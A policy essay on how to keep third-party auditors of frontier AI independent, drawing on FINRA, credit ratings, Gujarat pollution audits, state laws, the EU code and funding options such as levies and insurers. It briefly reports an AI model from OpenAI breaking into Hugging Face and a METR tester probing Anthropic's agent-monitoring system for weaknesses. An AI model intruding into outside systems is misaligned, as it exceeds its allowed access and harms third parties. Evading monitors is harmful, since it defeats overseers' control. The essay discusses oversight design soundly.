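The SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA's rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can change them. It also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officials for cause.

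This supervision matters because FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), once failed investors by going easy on its own members. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, which found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them in odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price, which went to the dealers, at 25 cents or more, when competition could have brought it down to 12.5 cents.

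An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules and had given dealers too much influence over how it regulated them. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD also separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave outsiders more seats. Much of what now makes FINRA a respectable model therefore exists because the SEC imposed it from outside in response to a scandal.

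An AI standards body would lack most of these conditions unless Congress created them. The three companies could agree to fund it and accept its verdicts, but a company that disliked a verdict could leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA has to leave the business.

The number of funders also matters. Suppose six developers share the cost of a testing body equally. If one leaves, the other five must each pay 20% more or the body must shrink by a sixth, so it has a reason to keep all six content. FINRA's largest members pay far more than its small ones, but no single firm can threaten its budget by leaving. Its members also have different interests, and a small broker will often object to a rule that suits a big bank. Frontier developers are more alike, and the six might agree on tests that are cheap for all of them to pass, or expensive enough to keep out newcomers,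 which is what the startups feared from CHAI.

No federal agency now has the authority over AI that the SEC has over brokers, which could be a legal as well as a practical problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without government supervision. If Congress gave an AI industry body the power to block a release, companies could raise the same objection unless an agency could review the body's decisions before they took effect.

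A body without that power could still be useful, since it could pool scarce experts and use the same tests on every company's models. This would end auditor shopping among its members and, unlike the accord, take the choice of examiner away from the individual developer. But its members would still jointly control its budget, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, such as agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix deficiencies. FINRA has all three, mostly because the law gave them to it.

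Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and three or four Chinese developers evaluate one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills and some reason to look hard for faults. But they also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they criticize will later examine them. The big accounting firms reviewed one another so gently that Deloitte approved Andersen's quality controls after Enron's bankruptcy. Developers would also be reluctant to show unreleased models to competitors.

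### Three state laws

Lawmakers in Illinois, California and Virginia have acted while Congress has not. Each state addressed a different part of the problem, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026). The Coalition is an advocacy group that favours such laws. Its staff suggested wording for the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

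Only the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), requires audits. Frontier developers must have an independent third-party audit every year, and the Act covers auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it yearly and release a transparency report before deploying a new model. An auditor can therefore compare what a company does with what it has told the public.

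Publication clearly improves on the accord, since customers and journalists could read the results too. But the developer must arrange the audit and will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as listed companies do. Much will then depend on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent". An ISO-style reading would stop an auditor from advising the client on its controls, while a looser one would allow this if the auditor disclosed the work.

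California passed two laws on who may audit AI, rather than on who must be audited. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of "stakeholders" to set standards and procedures for the auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. The register could deter bad work, because an auditor removed from it loses all its Californian business, not just one client. But the rules on independence could come largely from the working groups, and developers are obvious stakeholders. If they fill the groups, they will help define how independent their own auditors must be, much as companies on JTC 21 shape the standards for their own products.

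Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to recommend how the state could license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition hopes that the technology industry around Washington will make Virginia "fertile ground" for new auditing firms. That hope is reasonable, but a state that wants to attract auditors has some reason to keep its licence easy to get. If other states accepted a Virginian licence, auditors could shop for a licensing authority as companies shop for auditors.

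The Coalition argues that auditors will be careful because their reputations depend on their work, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen. That example is weak support, since the risk of collapse did not make Andersen's Houston partners careful. The future of state laws is also uncertain, because Congress has tried to override state AI rules before and a later attempt could remove the Illinois mandate.

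### The FRONTIER Act and the European code

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI backed it in September. A company may support such a law out of conviction, but it would also benefit because its rivals would face the same scrutiny. OpenAI has reportedly sought significant control over what its own evaluators may publish, so its support for embedding evaluators does not show how freely they could report.

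A developer that dislikes an evaluator can currently end the arrangement. Under a legal mandate, it would have to find another evaluator and, if the law required it, explain the change. It could still look for a more lenient one unless someone else made the appointment. The bill's prospects are poor because Trump opposes federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that earlier proposals from a House task force were obsolete.

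The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

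A developer that follows the safety chapter must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It does not need external evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment.

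The second exception makes sense while qualified evaluators are rare, but it gives developers a reason to set a high bar for qualification. A company that sets demanding criteria, offers a short testing period and finds no qualified evaluator willing to do the work has met the requirement. Developers also choose the evaluators.

The code is stronger on who sees the results. The developer reports to the Commission's AI Office on each model and includes the external evaluators' reports, or explains why there are none. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office can ask for more information, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad report therefore reaches a regulator that can act on it, which the accord does not ensure. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, is still subject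 to the Act and must show in another way that it complies.

The code's eighth commitment also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a company's internal auditors could do this and which risks they should cover, from dangerous capabilities to access controls and incident logging. Internal auditors can see more than outsiders because they work at the company all year and it has less reason to withhold secrets from them. But they are employees, so their work is still a first-party assessment, useful mainly as a complement to an external one. The accord has the same division between an internal team and an outside auditor, but no regulator oversees them.

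### Who counts as neutral

All of these arrangements depend on examiners whom the different sides accept, but the two sides in American politics disagree about which examiners are acceptable. Before the accord, some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing safety groups were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics have also attacked individual evaluators, including some at METR, for links to effective altruism.

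The dispute intensified after OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated, and Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

This reply resolves most of the problem if nobody was discussing the board seat during the investigation. Rules for financial auditors treat a spouse on the client's board as a breach of independence, and the timing would matter under those rules too. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR not long before. Companies and safety officials respond to such complaints that the field has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to judging models. They are right about the skills, but these people could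 still stay out of cases involving their former employers.

The complaint about effective altruism concerns what evaluators believe, so a rule against financial ties cannot address it. The worry is presumably that people in the movement expect AI to cause a catastrophe and will find evidence for it wherever they look. METR's published work in 2026 gives this little support. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and the company's wording in November, but both times it agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low.

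The critics' two complaints also imply opposite biases, since closeness to the companies should make an evaluator too lenient and fear of AI should make one too harsh. Some people may well have both faults, but excluding everyone open to either complaint would leave few who know how frontier models work.

Other candidates are less controversial but have less relevant experience. A former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect matters such as how often a model writes insecure code. Like Desai, Syphard has a service to sell. Firms like theirs are unlikely to be accused of belonging to a movement, but unlike METR, they depend on client fees. The accord's signatories have until the end of December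 to choose either kind of auditor, and they do not have to explain their choice publicly.

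## Which independence safeguards frontier AI auditing would need

The accord, the state laws and the plan for an industry body all borrow from older fields, so the results of similar arrangements there are some guide to how well they might work.

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who chose the examiner | Who paid | Who checked the examiner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's planned laboratories | CHAI, an accreditor and some would-be laboratories | Never settled | Never settled | CHAI | No such laboratory opened |
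| Hospital AI certificates | The accreditors, advised by hospitals and vendors | The applicant | The applicant | No public body | No outcome data yet |
| Ratings of mortgage securities | Each rating agency | The bank arranging the deal | The same bank | The SEC, from 2007 | Far too many AAA ratings |
| American company audits since 2002 | The PCAOB | The company's audit committee | The company | The PCAOB, under the SEC | Probably better audits |
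| Gujarat's old pollution audits | The state | The plant | The plant | The state regulator, mostly on paper | False passes on 29% of readings |
| The Gujarat trial | The state | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, by repeating readings | About 80% fewer false passes |
| New York car tests | The state | The motorist | The motorist | The state, partly undercover | More passes where garages had more rivals |
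| EU rules for high-risk AI | A committee with many company employees | Usually nobody, as the provider assesses itself | The provider | National authorities | Standards late |
| Frontier evaluators today | The evaluators | The developer, by granting access | Donors, sometimes the developer | Nobody | Some critical reports, with redactions |

The Gujarat trial is the clearest success, but it is also one of the cases least like frontier AI because a second team could repeat each measurement. Rating agencies' mistakes took longer to appear but eventually showed up as defaults. An auditor who reports that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe may never face such a test, because if no catastrophe happens, the outcome won't show whether the audit was careful.

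Frontier AI auditors would also have very few potential clients, which makes their market more like the one for subprime mortgage ratings. Gujarat had so many plants that no single one mattered much to an auditor, but a rating agency had good reason to fear losing any of the large arrangers.

### What each safeguard changes

An auditor gains by shading a report in the client's favor when q × F > p × L, where q is the chance of losing the client, F is the fees at stake, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss from exposure. Most safeguards change one of these four terms.

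| Term | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| q | Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | A randomized trial in Gujarat, but only as part of a package |
| F | A cap on income from one client | Analogy with accounting |
| F | A ban on selling consulting to audit clients | Mixed: researchers disagree about whether consulting made accounts less reliable |
| p | Back-checks and inspections | The Gujarat package, and comparisons of countries that did and did not admit PCAOB inspectors |
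| p | A right to publish findings | Analogy, plus a few critical METR reports |
| L | Liability, fines and loss of a licence | Weak: New York garages were lenient even though the state could revoke their licences |

An auditor's expected loss from displeasing a company is the chance of being replaced (q) multiplied by the fees at stake (F), so an auditor whom the company cannot replace has little to fear even from a very large client. Assigning auditors to companies can therefore provide much of the protection of a revenue cap. A cap does not remove the need for assignment, because a company can still dismiss an auditor that earns only 10% of its income from that company.

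This formula leaves out shares and job offers, which an honest report can make less valuable even if the auditor keeps the client. If H is that loss, shading the report pays when q × F + H is greater than p × L. Suppose a lead auditor owns $2 million of a developer's shares and an unfavorable report would lower their price by 5%. An honest report would cost the auditor $100,000, and random assignment would not remove that loss. An auditing system therefore needs separate rules on shareholdings and job moves, even if it solves the problem of fees.

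Raising L has limits, because an auditor with $10 million in assets cannot pay more than that, whatever a court awards. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors with little capital may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. They recommend legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, drafted so that somebody remains liable for any harm. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. Signing puts part of L on the person making the judgment, instead of leaving it to the whole firm, as happened at Arthur Andersen.

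Some laws could increase the pressure on auditors by making a favourable report more valuable. Connecticut's pilot programme, enacted this year, lets the state approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticizes this and similar schemes because developers would typically choose and pay the certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

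### The proposals of Brundage and colleagues

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for both individual auditors and the firms that employ them. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts hold equity in AI companies that a complete ban might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues also note that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. This should be less of a problem for former Anthropic employees now that the company's shares trade publicly.

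Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, but don't specify how long these should last. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to delay the move or leave the assessment. If a long gap would exclude too many people, someone who recently worked for the developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor might then act as a "front" for a subcontractor who did the real work.

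Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and in private, so a developer can favour the evaluator that asks for the least. Standard terms on access, independence and reporting would stop evaluators from competing by asking for less, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator.

An accreditation programme would test auditors' basic competence and add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and it could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

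The overseer could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This is probably the closest frontier AI auditing can come to Gujarat's back-checks, which repeated physical measurements of dust in chimneys. It is a weaker check because two auditors can reach the same judgment for the same bad reason.

Weil argues that the government would need expertise to oversee private verifiers well, but that it uses them because it lacks that expertise. This is a serious objection to any overseer that second-guesses technical conclusions, but a much weaker one to an overseer that checks shareholdings, contracts and test records.

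In January, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors, but they did not recommend a particular one. The accord's signatories have the same deadline to hire auditors themselves.

### Why a revenue cap is hard to meet

Accounting rules often set 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the point at which it depends too much on one client. If an auditor worked only for the six accord companies and each paid the same fee, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which is above both benchmarks. The auditor would need seven equal clients to meet the 15% benchmark and ten to meet the 10% benchmark.

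Adding Microsoft and Amazon brings the total to eight clients, each providing 12.5% of the auditor's income. An auditor that did no other work would therefore need almost every large American developer as a client to meet the looser benchmark, which would make it close to a monopoly, and it still could not meet the stricter one. If two auditors split the eight companies equally, each client would provide 25% of its auditor's income.

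Income from other work makes the cap easier to meet. If each of the six companies pays $2 million, the auditor needs a total income of $13.3 million to meet the 15% benchmark and $20 million to meet the 10% one, so it must earn at least $1.3 million or $8 million elsewhere. An auditor with only one frontier client would need $11.3 million or $18 million from other sources. Brundage and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

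A cap on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client favours large accounting and consulting firms, which could meet it without changing anything. It would not have constrained Andersen, because Enron provided a very small share of its revenue. A useful cap would also limit how much of a lead auditor's pay depends on one client. Developers want to keep evaluators from working for rivals, which would make any cap harder to meet.

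### Who else could pay

Changing who pays will help little if the developer can still choose the auditor. The alternatives below differ in who would make that choice and what they would want from the audit.

#### Insurers

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers assess the risk. An insurer that underestimates it has to pay the claims, so it wants an accurate assessment. It could also make coverage conditional on the developer fixing a problem. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that lost money when buildings burned.

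An insurer covering many parties may also value safety more than any one of them does. A post from the Institute for Law and AI, written by an employee of an AI insurance company, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours, so an insurer of the whole neighbourhood gains from all of that protection.

The insurer's incentive weakens for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, or 1% of that. Weil acknowledges this limit and proposes making insurers disclose their assessments and bear liability for false ones, with public oversight of extreme risks. He also points out that measures against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during testing,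 reduce the extreme risks too.

The disclosure rule is important because an insurer has another conflict of interest. It pays when victims win lawsuits against the developer, so it may prefer not to disclose a finding that would help them. Developers could also shop for an insurer with lenient assessors, although a careless insurer would eventually lose money on ordinary claims.

Insurers may not want the job either. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames insurers' inability to see how their customers use and control AI. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature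 and never developed a way to verify customers' security. A legal requirement to buy insurance would create demand, but insurers would still need to learn how to judge a frontier model.

#### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start it.

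Paying assessors from a shared industry fund would end the direct commercial tie between an assessor and a developer. But if contributions are voluntary, the companies together can still withhold money from a fund whose assessors displease them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts, has substantial legal separation from the company. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and trustees must consent before a member's contract ends early. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

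#### A compulsory levy

A mandatory levy prevents developers from opting out of funding audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might work. A law would require companies to pay, as listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A fund administrator with no company or evaluator in its governance would invite qualified evaluators to submit plans and prices. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignments. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

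The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. They would also earn nothing extra for finding more failures, because a bounty for each fault would tempt them to exaggerate. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from such a fund, though the design would also restrict them.

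The fund would become every evaluator's main customer, so evaluators would have reason to please its managers. Whoever approves the fund's budget would also have power over it, as the SEC does over the PCAOB. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse for accreditation and funding. Kalkar and colleagues would put the fund under the body that approves evaluators but govern it separately. Separate governance seems safer, because a body that has spent heavily on an evaluator may be slow to disqualify it.

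#### Regulators and donors

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. When the regulator does, the firm has little influence over the reviewer, but the reviewer may want more work from the regulator. That is a problem if the regulator has previously promoted the technology or approved the product.

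Donors are now the usual alternative source of funding. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the backers of the nonprofit he co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing, including the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Several developers have also offered free use of their models. No donor provides most of the money, which limits each one's influence. Yet an insurer that uses audits gains if they become common, and an employee with shares gains if the company does well. Donations can also stop at any time, whereas a legal duty to audit lasts for years.

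For frontier AI, a compulsory levy with an independent administrator seems the best of these options because it is the only one that takes both the choice of auditor and the decision to fund audits away from the developer. Insurers could add a useful second check on ordinary harms. The levy needs legislation, however, so a voluntary fund could start sooner.

### Guaranteed access

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that even an auditor with secure funding needs access to the models and the developer's permission to assess them, so access needs its own safeguard.

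*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get the same access as a developer's employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer could refuse a request only by giving the evaluator a specific reason. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control, though the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

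Early assessments fell well short of this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and better funding would not have changed either restriction.

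A right of access also needs a consequence for refusal, because a developer with something to hide might otherwise do better by refusing access than by allowing the audit. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a finding and send disputes to an arbitrator with binding powers.

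Advance notice can also weaken an inspection. KPMG improved its files when it knew which audits the PCAOB would inspect. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option, which would be harder for a developer to prepare for. For routine work they prefer continuous access, which also gives developers no inspection day to prepare for.

### Objections

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that developers can also hire them away. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. This would supply most of the skills, but few people who know how developers train the latest models. For those few,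 a narrow role with full disclosure is more realistic than a strict ban.

Developers also worry about protecting their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises and requiring a cooling-off period before they move elsewhere. The cooling-off period protects trade secrets and also stops evaluators from using an audit to win their next job.

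The pace of AI development creates a different difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Choosing an auditor before every release would take up much of that time. A fund could instead appoint one to each developer for a non-renewable term of, say, three years. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works, and nothing to gain from a friendly report in the final year. Koivula and Tlaie likewise suggest rotating assessors after a set period, because long relationships create dependence.

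Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Kahn reports that AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, wants $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, ten auditors at each of eight developers would cost about $37 million a year in total, excluding any extra computing power. The contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would raise at least twice as much from eight companies. The objection is stronger for small developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might give up on a product if they had to pay for an audit.

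The hardest objection is political, because an overseer with real power is worth capturing and each side in American politics suspects the evaluators the other trusts. Kalkar and colleagues consider financial conflicts manageable but leave political and ideological ones to further research. They do suggest that legislators decide which risks matter, a standards body set the criteria, and auditors report evidence without deciding whether a company may release a model. This would leave a partisan auditor fewer decisions to influence, though the auditor could still choose evidence for partisan reasons.

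Brundage and colleagues would also let several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members. That would make it harder for one administration to replace the whole board, as the SEC nearly did at the PCAOB, but the present American government seems very unlikely to agree to it. An easier safeguard would be for the overseer to publish its criteria and the names of its evaluators. This would avoid the complaint that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made about the White House's unpublished testing framework.

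### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the one developers and evaluators accept most readily. It is AEF-1's main rule for conflicts that do not amount to control. But disclosure does not change the fees at stake or the chance of losing them, and it can make advice worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects people who receive advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $16, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew of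 the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount that a warned listener will apply, or they may feel freer to exaggerate after giving a fair warning. Either could affect an auditor who has declared a conflict, though the experiment involved small sums and advisers with no reputation to protect. METR's readers include rivals and critics who go through its disclosures line by line, so they are probably better than the volunteers at discounting what they read.

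Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. This suggests that AI auditing needs different rules for different conflicts. An evaluator can sell shares, postpone job talks or take one person off a team, and a duty to disclose may be enough to persuade many of them to do it. But every evaluator needs access to the models, and an auditor hired by the developer depends on its fees. Disclosing these conflicts informs readers but doesn't remove the pressure on the auditor, so reducing it requires rules on assignment, funding and access.

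Those rules also need disclosure, because an overseer cannot enforce a 15% cap without knowing an auditor's income from each client, or a cooling-off period without knowing where the auditor's staff worked before.
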